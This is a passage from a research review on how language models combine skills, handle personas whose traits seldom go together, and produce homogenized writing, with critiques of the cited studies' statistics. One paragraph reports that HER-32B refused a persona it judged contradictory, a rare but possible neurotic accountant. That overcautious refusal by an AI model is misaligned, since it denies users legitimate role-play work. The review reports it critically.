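The argument for five skills depends on the size of GPT-4's training set, which OpenAI has not published. In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) recalculated the limit for 2 trillion tokens, the amount Meta used for Llama 2. The limit rose from 7% to 11%, just below GPT-4's score of 12%, and they note that GPT-4 may have been trained on more text. With more than about 2.1 trillion tokens, the limit would pass 12% and the argument would fail.

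The strict scores also seem to rest on very few successes. Yu and colleagues describe them as the original results after removing combinations that include a common skill. Of 100 random combinations of five skills, only about 39 would remain, so a score of 12% would mean about five successes. A true success rate from about 4% to 27% could plausibly produce that result, including the original limit of 7%.

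The researchers measured how often skills appear in three-sentence passages, but an answer can have four sentences when it combines five skills, and five sentences when it combines six. If longer passages contain proportionally more skills, the limit rises to about 29% for five skills and 2% for six.

The result for six skills is therefore the better evidence. It would hold for a training set of up to about 4.6 trillion tokens with the correction for length, or nearly 100 trillion without it. GPT-4 probably wrote some combinations that weren't in its training data, but the calculation doesn't prove it.

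The grading adds more uncertainty. Llama 2 70B gave its own texts full marks on 47% of the three-skill combinations, while GPT-4 gave those texts full marks on 2%. Yu and colleagues found that both models favoured their own families, though GPT-4 did so less. In a small trial, five researchers graded five of GPT-4's texts, and their grades differed from one another about as much as their average differed from GPT-4's grades. The researchers were stricter about whether a text made sense, while the model graders usually gave that point to more than 90% of texts. If GPT-4 graded two or three of its own texts too generously, its corrected score for five skills could fall below even the original limit. But a generous grader would also have found more skills in the training passages, which would have raised the limit.

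Even if every number were exact, a new combination could still be a familiar kind of task. Writers often let a boastful character make excuses, and a metaphor can go into a sentence on almost any topic. When a test asks for k skills in k − 1 sentences, only one sentence has to show two skills, and the others can show one each. A model that had learned to write such sentences on any topic could handle billions of new combinations the same way. That ability would be useful, but it wouldn't show that the model could work out an unfamiliar relation between two subjects.

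Yu and colleagues also discarded skills that were hard to combine with others or too specialized to fit many topics. This makes sense for a test of writing, but it leaves out difficult pairings like maritime salvage law and sourdough. The grading gives no separate credit for connecting the parts. Under similar rules, a few sentences about salvage followed by one about bread could earn a point for each subject, even if the mention of bread did nothing to help a baker understand the law.

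### Learning to combine from examples

Zhao and colleagues, four of whom had worked on Skill-Mix, tested whether a small model can learn to combine skills by training on texts that combine them well. They used 53 literary and rhetorical skills for training and held out 48 skills from other areas, such as logic, common sense and reasoning about other people's minds. They also held out half the topics.

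GPT-4 wrote the training texts, and the researchers kept only those with full marks, which left 4,077 texts with one skill, 6,277 with two and 3,603 with three. The texts with one skill also covered the held-out skills, so the models could learn each of these separately, but no text with two or three skills included a held-out skill.

The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B and tested them on combinations of held-out skills. The table shows the percentage with full marks from GPT-4, with Llama before the slash and Mistral after it:

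| Skills in each fine-tuning text | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 28 / 48 | 4 / 8 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| One | 43 / 64 | 5 / 20 | 1 / 5 | 0 / 4 |
| One or two | 75 / 85 | 25 / 37 | 5 / 17 | 2 / 10 |
| One, two or three | 78 / 86 | 37 / 49 | 9 / 26 | 2 / 13 |

Training on combinations helped the models combine skills they had only been trained on separately. They also got better at combining four skills after training on combinations of at most three, although Llama still failed more than 90% of the time.

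In the row for texts with one skill, training raised Llama's success rate with a single held-out skill from 46% to 87%, but raised its score for three skills only from 4% to 5%. Better knowledge of individual skills therefore can't explain most of the gains from the texts with two and three skills. Neither can familiarity with the test's format, because Llama also learned the format from the one-skill texts.

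The number of skills combined in each training text mattered more than the number of texts. In tests covering all the skills, Llama succeeded on 11% of four-skill combinations after training on 8,000 texts, some of which combined three skills, but on 1% after training on about 10,000 texts that combined at most two.

GPT-4 both wrote the training texts and graded the results, so its grades might have favoured models that had learned to imitate it. To check this, Zhao and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus grade the same tests. Claude gave higher marks overall. For three skills, it gave the fine-tuned Llama full marks on 57% of combinations, compared with 33% from GPT-4. The improvement was still large under Claude's grading, since the original Llama scored 7%.

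These results suggest that a model doesn't need examples of every pairing. But the skills are all ways of writing or arguing, and Zhao and colleagues call them "near relatives". The experiment doesn't show whether practice with rhetoric would help a model explain shipping law through baking. Because of the cost, the researchers didn't repeat the training with different random seeds, so smaller differences in the table may not be reliable.

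### Combining skills learned separately

Fine-tuning can damage skills that a model already has. To avoid this, Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (*Skill Neologisms*, 2026) added new "words" to the model's vocabulary, each standing for a skill, and left the rest of the model unchanged. A language model represents every word or piece of a word as a list of numbers. For each skill, the researchers added 20 such lists and adjusted them until including them in a prompt made the model perform the skill.

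Most of their tests used operations on digits. For example, shifting the digits of 472 one place to the right gives 247. The base model was a version of Qwen2.5 0.5B that could already perform several operations, such as adding 1 to each digit. The researchers trained it on a new skill together with all but one of these operations, then tested the new skill with the operation they had left out.

More complex training examples generally helped here too. One new skill replaced each odd digit with 0 and each even digit with 1. When the training examples used this skill only by itself, the model combined it correctly with the omitted operation 36% of the time. With the total number of examples unchanged, accuracy rose to 60% when they used up to two operations and to 85% when they used up to three.

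The researchers also taught Llama 3.2 3B two of the Skill-Mix skills, modus ponens and the statistical syllogism, in separate training runs. GPT-5 wrote 300 examples for each skill, none of which required both. When the prompt included both sets of new words, most of the model's texts showed both skills, as graded by GPT-5. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one pair of skills, and both are forms of argument with similar structures.

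*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) reports much less favourable results for the same method. It repeated the digit experiment and scored each order of the two new skills separately. The model was right 12.5% to 13.6% of the time in one order and 44.0% to 89.8% in the other, a difference that a single average would have hidden.

They then tested more skills in two settings. In the digit tasks, a first skill might shift 26647378 to the left to give 66473782, and a second might swap neighbouring digits to give 66747328. In the other setting, the skills edited a name or a total in a record. The model either applied both skills in one call, meaning a single run, or applied the first skill, wrote down the result and applied the second in another run. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

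| Model | Digits, one call | Digits, two calls | Records, one call | Records, two calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 6.4 | 100.0 | 7.6 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.3 | 99.9 | 1.1 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.9 | 88.2 | 2.0 | 99.0 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 2.7 | 100.0 | – | – |

The models could perform each skill separately but almost never both at once. They could combine the skills when the intermediate result was written down, as with two-hop questions. The two-call method also uses more computation, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from writing down the result.

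In its wrong answers on records, the model usually made the first edit (60% to 72% of the time) but made the second much less often (10% to 30%), so it often seems to have dropped one of the two tasks. On digits, most wrong answers didn't match the result of applying either skill alone.

In another experiment, the researchers retrained each skill alongside fixed, already trained partners, and median accuracy on the two smaller Qwen models rose to 98.0% and 95.3%. They then replaced each partner with a separately trained version of the same operation. The replacements were at least 90% accurate on their own, but accuracy on the combinations fell to 12.7% and 0.5%. The skills had mostly adapted to the particular numbers that represented their partners rather than to the operations those partners performed.

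Repairing the combinations had the same weakness. In one set of skills on the smallest Qwen model, the researchers retrained the second skill on its combinations with several first skills. Accuracy was 90.4% with those first skills but only 10.4% with a held-out first skill, compared with 5.7% before any repair. Retraining on only eight combined examples also reduced the retrained skill's median accuracy by itself to between 0.9% and 23.0%. When the researchers added examples of the original task, doubling the total number of examples, it stayed at 88.9% or higher.

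These results conflict with Zhao and colleagues' finding that practice with some combinations helps with others, most likely because the skills were stored differently. Zhao and colleagues trained the whole model on readable text, while the later researchers trained small blocks of numbers separately and then combined them. Their data supports this explanation. When they gave the 7B model written instructions with worked examples instead of learned blocks, one call came within 10 percentage points of two calls on 16 of the 18 pairs that edited different parts of a record. The learned blocks failed on all 18. Written instructions worked less well when both edits changed the same part and their order mattered. Prompts typed in ordinary English are therefore unlikely to fail at rates like those in the table above.

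### When examples in the prompt hurt

Users often include examples in a prompt to show the model what they want. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, found that when a task combines two skills, giving examples of each can make the model less accurate.

One study used word puzzles in which symbols stood for instructions. An asterisk before a pair of words means "give the opposites", so "Dry Lie" becomes "Wet Stand". A hash sign after the pair means "swap the words", so "Sad Less" becomes "Less Sad". With both symbols, "Rich Humble" should become "Proud Poor". The prompts contained examples of each separate task, and sometimes a few of the combined task, in random order. The study tested 12 open models on nine combinations of this kind.

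More examples of the combined task improved accuracy, but more examples of the separate tasks usually reduced it. For Llama 13B, average accuracy fell by 7.5% when the number of examples for each separate task rose from 2 to 30. The models often performed only one of the two tasks, and they were more likely to perform a task when the prompt contained more examples of it. This resembles knowledge overshadowing, but here the imbalance was in the prompt instead of the training data.

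Showing the intermediate result in the combined examples did not reliably help, because some models applied the wrong task at one of the steps. Given the puzzle "Grow Respect", for instance, a model correctly wrote the opposites, "Shrink Disrespect". It should then have only swapped the words, but it also reversed their meanings again and answered "Respect Grow".

Liu and colleagues had more success when they labelled the steps. They rewrote each example as a sequence of numbered steps and put question marks wherever a separate task had no step of its own. The model could then see that "opposites" belonged to the first part of the procedure and "swap" to the second. The table shows average accuracy with 30 examples of each separate task and two of the combined one:

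| Model | Answers only | Intermediate results | Labelled steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 80.8% | 77.6% | 87.2% |
| Mistral 8x7B | 71.2% | 77.6% | 87.5% |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 8B | 58.2% | 60.7% | 75.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.2% | 92.2% | 91.3% |

Llama 3.3, a newer model, gained as much from ordinary intermediate results as from labelled steps, so the labels may matter less for stronger models. Liu and colleagues did not test the most powerful models of the time, such as GPT-5. The puzzles also depended unusually heavily on the examples, because nothing else in the prompt explained what symbols such as the asterisk meant, whereas a prompt about salvage law states its task in words. Still, a prompt with several example legal summaries and several baking tips might work better with one example that explains an unfamiliar subject through a familiar trade.

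### Combining methods in mathematics

In mathematics, researchers can design problems that require two skills together. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) builds a test of this kind from 40 problem templates in areas such as algebra, geometry and number theory. A program generates the problems and calculates the answers, so the scores don't depend on a grader's leniency.

For one combination, the training problems cover two separate methods: finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers, and finding the roots of a polynomial, which involves factorizing it. The test problem is to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials:

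x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 = (x² + 1)(x³ − 1)

x⁴ − 3x² − 4 = (x² + 1)(x² − 4)

Factorizing the polynomials gives the answer, x² + 1. A model that can apply both methods still has to connect them by treating factors of polynomials like factors of whole numbers. Sun and colleagues chose combinations that require this kind of connection and excluded those that a model could solve by applying one method after the other.

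After fine-tuning on the separate methods, models from the Qwen series became notably better at harder problems of the types they had practised, but improved much less on problems that combined the methods. They made little or no progress on a third group of problems, which required a new approach.

Sun and colleagues also tested leading models of 2025, whose accuracy fell towards zero as the problems became more complex. But complexity is a different difficulty from combining methods. The weak results on combinations come from the fine-tuned Qwen models, so they do not show that a stronger model with broader training in mathematics would fail to connect the two methods.

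Like Skill-Mix, the sourdough prompt has many acceptable answers, and a model can include both subjects without saying much about either. But to write a good explanation, the model also has to find something in a baker's work that behaves like a salvage reward, much as it has to find a new use for factors in the polynomial problem. A high score on Skill-Mix is therefore better evidence that a model will mention both subjects than that it will find a useful connection between them.

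## Personas and concepts with parts that seldom go together

A reply can mention every part of a prompt and still contradict one of them. To test for this, researchers describe a person whose traits seldom go together, such as a liberal who favours a larger military, and check whether the model's text fits the whole description. Models usually express the opinion they are given, but less often when that opinion is unusual for the person's group. Similarly, when given an unusual phrase such as "an apple on a toothpick", they tend to name properties that one of its parts already has rather than properties of the combination.

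### A liberal who wants a larger military

*Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (Liu, Diab and Fried, 2024) builds personas from the American Trends Panel, a series of Pew Research Center surveys. Each persona combines a group with a stance on one issue. The groups form three pairs: liberals and conservatives, Black and white people, and men and women. For each pair, the researchers chose 20 stances on which the two groups differed strongly. A persona is congruous if belonging to its group makes the stance more likely, and incongruous if it makes the stance less likely.

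The researchers left out stances that fewer than 5% of a group held, so the incongruous personas are unusual but not bizarre. In one Pew survey, 44.5% of self-described liberals and conservatives held at least one of the ten beliefs most typical of the other side.

The liberal who wants a larger military goes through the test as follows:

1. A Pew question about the size of the military supplies two opposing stances, that it should be greatly increased or greatly reduced.
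2. Liberals choose the first answer less often than conservatives do, so a liberal with this stance is incongruous.
3. The prompt describes a political liberal who believes the military should be greatly increased. It asks for a statement that this person would agree with but others would not. A second version of the prompt gives the stance before the group.
4. The model writes 50 statements for each version.
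5. GPT-4 compares each statement with the two stances and picks the one it supports more.

The steerability score is the percentage of statements that support the assigned stance. To invent two examples, "Our navy needs more ships and more sailors" would count as a success, and "We should move money from the Pentagon to schools" would count as a failure. Many liberals would make the second statement, but it contradicts the stance assigned to this liberal. If 38 of the 50 statements succeed, the score is 76%.

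People who labelled 1,200 of the statements mostly agreed with GPT-4 (an F1 score of 96.3%, where 100% is perfect agreement). The average scores for seven models, in %, were:

| Topic | Stance with no group | Congruous persona | Incongruous persona | Gap between personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6 | 92.5 | 75.9 | 16.6 |
| Race | 89.3 | 89.1 | 81.2 | 7.9 |
| Gender | 83.8 | 82.8 | 78.1 | 4.7 |

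The average gap is 9.7 percentage points. The models expressed the stances well when no group was specified. Adding a group that usually holds the stance made almost no difference, while adding one that usually rejects it lowered the score, so the difficulty came from combining the stance with that group.

The models could also have been expressing their own opinions. To check, Liu and colleagues gave each model the original survey questions as multiple choice. The stance a model chose matched the one it expressed more reliably in its statements only 51.5% of the time, which is close to chance. The researchers suggest instead that models overgeneralize from the group. Knowledge overshadowing could produce the same pattern, but they measured how common each stance is among people, not in the training text.

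The gap varied a lot between models. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 100% on congruous political personas and 83.5% on incongruous ones, but it had almost no gap on race or gender. Its statements were also much more alike than those of the other models. Model size had no consistent effect on the gap. In the Tulu 2 models, which are fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, the political gap was 24 to 26 points for the small versions and 9 to 11 points for the large ones. In Meta's own chat versions of Llama 2, it was about 15 points at both sizes.

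Scoring each statement as one stance or the other may exaggerate the problem. A liberal who favours a larger military might also want more diplomacy, and the grader would have to reduce that to a single stance. GPT-4 and the human raters sometimes disagreed about such mixed statements. One statement supported citizenship for undocumented immigrants, but only after a strict background check and a large fine. GPT-4 counted it as support for citizenship, while the human raters thought it more likely to come from someone who wanted tougher enforcement. If models write more mixed statements for incongruous personas, some of the gap reflects nuance rather than unfaithfulness.

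### When the usual opinion is a sound guess

One could object that a model that follows the group is using sound statistics. Suppose 20% of liberals want a larger military and the prompt describes someone only as a liberal. The best guess is that she does not want one, and it will be right 80% of the time. If she turns out to be one of the 20%, it would be unfair to call the model biased, because nothing in the prompt set her apart.

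The objection fails when the prompt states her opinion:

P(wants a larger military | liberal and wants a larger military) = 1

Every prompt in the persona study states the persona's stance, so the usual opinion in that group does not justify a response that contradicts it. This is true whether 20% or 2% of liberals share the stance.

User error could still justify the models' behaviour, but only if users stated the wrong stance very often. Suppose a quarter of a group holds a stance, and a model playing a member who holds it contradicts it in 24% of its statements, about the average for incongruous political personas. By Bayes' rule, users would have to get the stance wrong in nearly one prompt in ten for there to be a 24% chance that a user who stated it meant the opposite.

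The objection does hold for anything the prompt leaves open. If the prompt doesn't include the persona's opinion on immigration, the model has to infer it, and the persona's political group is useful evidence. The model should still use the whole description, because liberals who want a larger military may also differ from other liberals on immigration.

Even when the majority opinion is a good guess about one person, a model that always gives it can simulate a group poorly. If 80% of liberals hold an opinion and a researcher asks a model to play 1,000 different liberals, giving all of them that opinion leaves out the 200 who would disagree.

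### Predicting the answers of real people

A newer study mostly tests the case where the prompt leaves the answer open. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (Chu, Pong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same series of Pew surveys to test whether small open models can predict individual people's answers. The basic prompt describes a person by little more than political leaning and income, for example as a conservative who earns $50,000 to $60,000.

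Chu and colleagues classify people as incongruous if their answers differ from the most common answer in their group. This label covers 60.7% of their data, so it is much broader than in the earlier study. When a question has several options, most people can differ from the most common answer without holding a rare opinion.

The objection from statistics applies to the basic prompt. For example, one such prompt described a wealthy liberal only by her political leaning and income. The researchers call the model's reply a generic caricature because it presented college as unfairly hard to get into, but nothing in the prompt indicated that she thought otherwise.

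The researchers propose a remedy called QuirkyMind, which leaves the original model's parameters unchanged and adds small trainable parts to it. One part turns a summary of the person's background and the question into 32 extra "words", similar to those Berthon and colleagues used for skills, that go into the model with the prompt. Training then works through a series of the person's earlier answers and alternates between two goals. The first is to move the model's internal representation of the person closer to the right answer and away from the wrong ones. The second is to make the right answer more probable as text. A last round of training adapts the model to the task. The percentages of correct predictions were:

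| Model | Basic prompt, congruous | Basic prompt, incongruous | QuirkyMind, congruous | QuirkyMind, incongruous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.6 | 28.4 | 35.4 | 33.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29.3 | 27.8 | 39.8 | 36.5 |
| Mistral 3 8B | 28.5 | 26.8 | 40.6 | 38.2 |

With the basic prompt, the gap was at most 1.7 points. A model that relied heavily on each group's usual answer would have done much better on the congruous people than on the incongruous ones. These models were closer to guessing at random, which gives 25% on a question with four options.

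QuirkyMind improved the predictions for both kinds of people, but the gap between them grew slightly for all three models, so the results don't show that it especially helps unusual people. Some of the improvement may come from the earlier answers, which contain information that the basic prompt lacks. The training probably contributes too, since leaving out its first goal lowered Llama's accuracy on all seven survey topics.

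The paper reports that QuirkyMind raised Llama's accuracy on political questions from 13.8% to 48.4%, but this result is doubtful. In the breakdown by type of person, Llama's political accuracy with QuirkyMind is 17.9% for congruous people and 12.3% for incongruous ones, and no average of those two figures can be 48.4%. If political accuracy stayed at 13.8%, Llama's average over all topics would be about 36% instead of the reported 40.7%.

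Chu and colleagues also tested QuirkyMind on PersonaChat, a set of dialogues with mostly conventional characters. It was slightly less accurate than standard fine-tuning (97.6% against 99.9%) and used more varied wording. It also scored higher on a measure of stereotyping (0.86 against 0.73), a poor result for a method meant to preserve people's quirks.

### Descriptions with 26 attributes

Real descriptions of people often have many more parts. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 1,144 invented personas with 26 attributes each, including age, occupation, politics, hobbies and personality. They combined the attributes at random and removed impossible people, such as a five-year-old accountant, but kept unusual ones. They did not compare personas whose attributes usually go together with personas whose attributes seldom do, so the study shows how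 models handle long and often unusual descriptions, but not how much the unusual combinations affect the results.

When the models wrote detailed self-introductions, they mentioned some attributes much more often than others:

| Attribute | Introductions that mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Gender | 89% |
| Country | 86% |
| Politics | 57% |
| Age | 30% |
| Social class | 23% |

These figures come from keyword searches, which can miscount. A man who mentions his father counts as having stated his own gender, so the figure for gender is probably too high. A model can also convey class through a job or a neighbourhood without naming it, as people usually do, so the low figure for class is weak evidence that the models left it out.

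One model, HER-32B, sometimes refused to play a persona on the grounds that the description was contradictory. In one case it objected to an accountant with no education, which is a reasonable doubt. But it also objected that a neurotic and disagreeable person might not suit a stable career in accounting. Such accountants exist, so the model was rejecting a combination that is rare but possible.

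The models also took a personality questionnaire in character. Each persona had a high, neutral or low level of five traits, such as neuroticism. In the five models that followed these levels most closely, the high and low personas differed by 7.7 to 13.7 standard deviations on average. Xiao and colleagues compare this with differences between groups of real people, which are usually 0.1 to 0.5. This comparison makes the models' exaggeration look much larger than it is, because the personas differ on the trait being measured. If a trait follows a normal distribution, the top and bottom thirds of the population differ by about 4 standard deviations, which is still less than the difference between the personas.

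The researchers then compared the personas' answers with those of 2,058 real Americans. They counted a real person as covered if at least one persona's answers matched that person's about as closely as the most similar other people's answers did. Coverage ranged from 6% to 80% across models, so every model missed some kinds of real people. Adding more personas barely helped.

Extra training for role-play lowered coverage from 47% to 16% in a version of Llama 3.1 8B and from 64% to 56% in a version of Qwen3 32B. HER-32B, which adds reinforcement learning to similar training, had 38% coverage. Turning off Qwen3 32B's written reasoning left its coverage at 64%. Written reasoning helped models connect facts from separate training documents, but here the prompt already contained every attribute, so the models had less to retrieve.

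On a set of 131 moral dilemmas, a persona's politics explained at most 0.5% of the variation in answers. Politics seems to have had less influence here than in the earlier result, where political labels had too much, but the weak effect might be correct. The prompt told the models to judge each dilemma as an impartial observer, and the researchers had no human answers to compare with the models' answers.

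### When a combination changes its parts

A faithful reader of "peeled apple" has to do more than add "peeled" to "apple". The apple is now white, and it is no longer red. Song, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Is a Peeled Apple Still Red?*, tested whether language models understand such changes. They distinguish three kinds of property:

- A component property already belongs to one of the parts. A green apple is good for health because apples are.
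- An emergent property appears only in the combination. An apple on a toothpick is unstable, although people seldom think of apples or toothpicks that way.
- A cancelled property belongs to a part but not to the combination. A rotten apple is no longer crisp.

Here too, the usual answer is reliable only for the group it describes. For example, even if most apples are red, that is no reason to call a peeled apple red.

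The researchers collected phrases from sentences that make comparisons, such as an economy as unstable as an apple on a toothpick. They removed any phrase listed in ConceptNet, a database of everyday concepts. The remaining phrases had an average pointwise mutual information (PMI) of −1.03, which means their words appeared together about half as often as expected by chance. Two-word concepts in ConceptNet averaged 5.78, or about 55 times as often as expected by chance. The researchers calculated PMI from a collection of books and left out phrases that never occurred in it, so the typical phrase may be rarer still.

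Models had to name an emergent or cancelled property of a phrase, or invent a phrase that gives a noun a particular emergent property. For example, "a blue apple" makes an apple rare. GPT-4o rated from 0 to 1 how strongly the property applied to the phrase and to each part. The emergence score is

E = the rating for the phrase − the higher of the two ratings for its parts

with negative results counted as zero. Suppose "unstable" gets 0.9 for an apple on a toothpick, 0.1 for an apple and 0.3 for a toothpick. Its emergence score is 0.6. "Delicious" might also get 0.9 for the phrase, but it would get 0.9 for the apple too, so its score would be zero. The cancellation score reverses the subtraction. The average scores, multiplied by 100, were:

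| | Name an emergent property | Name a cancelled property | Invent a phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.8 | 55.5 | 20.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.6 | 59.8 | 24.2 |
| o1 | 43.5 | 68.4 | 32.6 |
| People | 49.2 | 58.6 | 38.0 |
| Answers in the dataset | 58.4 | 69.5 | 59.9 |

People did better than every model on the two tasks that involve emergent properties, but o1 was clearly better than people at naming cancelled properties. The comparison somewhat favours people, because Song and colleagues report the best result from up to three students per test sheet but average the models' scores. When they kept the best of five answers from o1, it beat the students on all three tasks. The scores don't separate rarer phrases from more common ones, so they can't show how much the rarity of a pairing contributed to the errors.

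The models typically erred by naming a property that fitted both the phrase and one of its parts. GPT-4o's emergent properties suited the phrases almost as well as the students' did (83.3 against 85.0), but they suited the parts better (44.1 against 37.7). This resembles falling back on the familiar part of a prompt. A reader could easily miss the mistake because the property is still true of the phrase, as "delicious" is of an apple on a toothpick.

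In another test, GPT-4o had to classify properties as emergent, component, cancelled or unrelated. It was right 56.4% of the time, compared with 81% for people. It wrongly judged that a phrase still had a cancelled property in 29% of cases, and it called most component properties emergent. It could usually tell when a property applied to a phrase but was much worse at telling where the property came from.

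Song and colleagues improved the results by having the model list concepts related to each part, discard the irrelevant ones and repeat this for up to five rounds before answering. With related concepts from ConceptNet, GPT-4o's score rose from 40.8 to 45.8 for naming emergent properties and from 20.4 to 26.9 for inventing phrases. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning raised the scores only to 42.4 and 23.1. None of the four studies tested the flagship models of late 2026, but o1 outscored GPT-4o at inventing phrases, so newer reasoning models may do better than the older scores suggest.

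## Writing and product ideas from unlikely pairings

A request for a poem or a product idea has no single right answer, so researchers judge the output by how varied or original it is. Models use stock wording on almost every subject, and in one experiment, distant pairings led to more original ideas than close ones. The available studies don't show that responses become more generic as pairings become rarer, which they should if unusual pairings pushed models towards a fallback.

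Homogenization means that outputs become alike across samples, prompts or models, which doesn't necessarily make them generic. If a hundred chatbots answered the sourdough prompt with a flooded bakery, their answers would be homogenized but not generic, because a flooded bakery suits hardly any other prompt. Most of the research measures homogenization.

### A million poems in familiar words

Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, paired each of 15 poetic forms with each of 248 subjects, making 3,720 combinations, such as a haiku about incarceration. Nineteen models each wrote a prompt for every combination, so that no single wording would shape all the results. Sixteen open-weight models then wrote about 1.13 million poems in response to the prompts.

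To measure how alike two poems are, the researchers divided the number of content words that appear in both by the number that appear in either:

overlap = words in both poems ÷ words in at least one of them

For example, two models wrote haiku about incarceration that begin "Cold stone walls confine" and "Cold steel walls confine". The haiku have 12 and 10 content words and share three, so the overlap is three out of 19 distinct words, or 0.16. Haiku by the same model on the same subject also had an average overlap of 0.16, the highest of any form. Couplets had the lowest, at 0.08. Some overlap is unavoidable, since two poems about prison may both need the word "cell".

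The stock words are more revealing, because they appeared across all the forms and subjects. Every model used "light" in more than 40% of its poems, and each family of models also had habits of its own:

| Model | Word or opening | Share of its poems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | "quiet" | 66% |
| Ministral 3 3B | "light" | 65% |
| Qwen3 models | "world" | up to 63% |
| Gemma 3 4B | "plea" | 53% |
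| Ministral 3 models | opens with "In twilight's hush" | 16.8% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | opens with "In the hush" | 7.9% |

No model outside the Gemma family used "plea" in more than 2% of its poems.

With each word counted once per poem, the most common 1% of words accounted for 46% to 62% of word occurrences, depending on the model, compared with 25% in a collection of 1,442 published human poems. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because each model wrote about 49 times as many poems as the human collection contains. A larger collection picks up more rare words, so its top 1% includes more words and usually covers more of the text. For example, the top 1% is 100 words in a collection with 10,000 different words and 500 words in one with 50,000. Matthews and Hamilton acknowledge that the collections differ in size and balance, but they did not draw samples of equal size to correct for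 it.

Rhymes were similarly concentrated, with the top 1% of rhyming pairs making up 31% to 50% of the rhymes in the models' poems, compared with 12% in the human poems. The researchers call the models lazy rather than incapable, because even the model with the smallest range rhymed 3,794 different words.

They also conclude that models approach human diversity when prompts are especially rare. Their results don't support this, because they averaged the overlap scores over all the subjects and never compared common pairs of form and subject with rare ones. The study therefore shows that the wording is generic overall, but not that rarity affects it. They could test the claim by comparing the score they already have for each combination with how often that form and subject occur together in a large collection of poetry.

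### How alike are different models?

Different models also give similar answers to the same request. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and had each model answer each request 50 times. They converted each answer to a list of numbers and measured how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers by different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a phone case, and two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page.

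A similarity of 0.8 means little without a baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared it with answers to unrelated requests, which usually score between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two sensible answers to the same request will be more alike than that, because they share a topic and a format. For a stricter baseline, they used answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They identified different ideas in two ways, by having a language model label each answer and by grouping the lists of numbers into clusters:

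| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | about 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas (labels) | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same request, different ideas (clusters) | 0.72 | 32% |
| Same request, all pairs | not given | 61% |

Jiang and colleagues obtained the last figure with a sampling method intended to increase variety. Pairs overall exceed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so some homogenization remains, though much less than the first comparison suggested. Jiang and colleagues now describe their original baseline as only a reference for the scale.

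Their best-known example was a request for a metaphor about time. In a two-dimensional plot, the answers seemed to form two groups, one about rivers and one about weavers. When Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 label what each answer compared time to, they found one dominant idea and many rare ones. In answers from 43 of the models in the original study, 90.2% mentioned a river and only 3.3% mentioned weaving. In new answers from 15 more recent models, 80.5% mentioned a river. Answers about time were among the least varied across the 12 topics they tested, so this example makes answers on other topics look more uniform than they are.

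Neither study has a human baseline. People have compared time to a river since at least Heraclitus, and a group of human writers might do so nearly as often as the models. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but discarded them because they suspected that most came from language models.

### Where the likeness begins

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) compared published versions of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 from several stages of training. Answers to the same 100 requests were already very similar after the first stage of fine-tuning, which teaches a model to follow instructions. Most requests had an average similarity above 0.7. Later training on preferences and rewards raised the scores only slightly.

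The researchers then tested whether this first stage creates the similarity or only reveals it. They fine-tuned the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. None of the metaphors were about the five test topics: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. The model still developed a favourite comparison for most of these topics, such as a river for time.

Next, they added one metaphor for each test topic to the training examples. Some used a comparison the model already favoured, while others used an implausible food, such as time as a sandwich. They sampled 100 new metaphors per topic:

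| Comparison in the added metaphor | Share of new metaphors that used it |
|---|---|
| The model's favourite | 48% to 92% |
| Its sixth most frequent | 1% to 12% |
| An implausible food | did not take hold |

A single example was enough to strengthen a common pairing but not to establish a strange one. Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can amplify a habit but cannot introduce one. That conclusion is too strong, because in another run they included the same food metaphor for time five to seven times, and the model did learn it. The experiment also tests only what a model writes by default, not whether it could compare time to a sandwich if asked.

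Models have similar preferences before any fine-tuning, although the prompt affects how strongly they show them. After a plain opening, such as "Here is a metaphor about time", the models used varied comparisons, including a rubber band and a worm. When the researchers added "Sure! Happy to help." at the start, Llama 3.1 compared time to a river in 87% of its metaphors, while OLMo 3 and Qwen3 compared it to a thief in 85% and 76% of theirs. This agrees with Kwon and Zou's finding that the chat format makes replies more alike when prompts have almost no topic.

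The likeness therefore probably begins in pretraining, but these experiments do not cleanly separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning. Fortier and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 may have needed less prompting to converge because recent pretraining text may already include chatbot conversations. The most common comparisons also sometimes changed between the pretrained and fine-tuned versions of Llama. In a preliminary analysis, frequency in the pretraining text alone did not predict which outputs would converge, so repetition of the most frequent text cannot fully explain homogenization.

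### Product ideas from a random source

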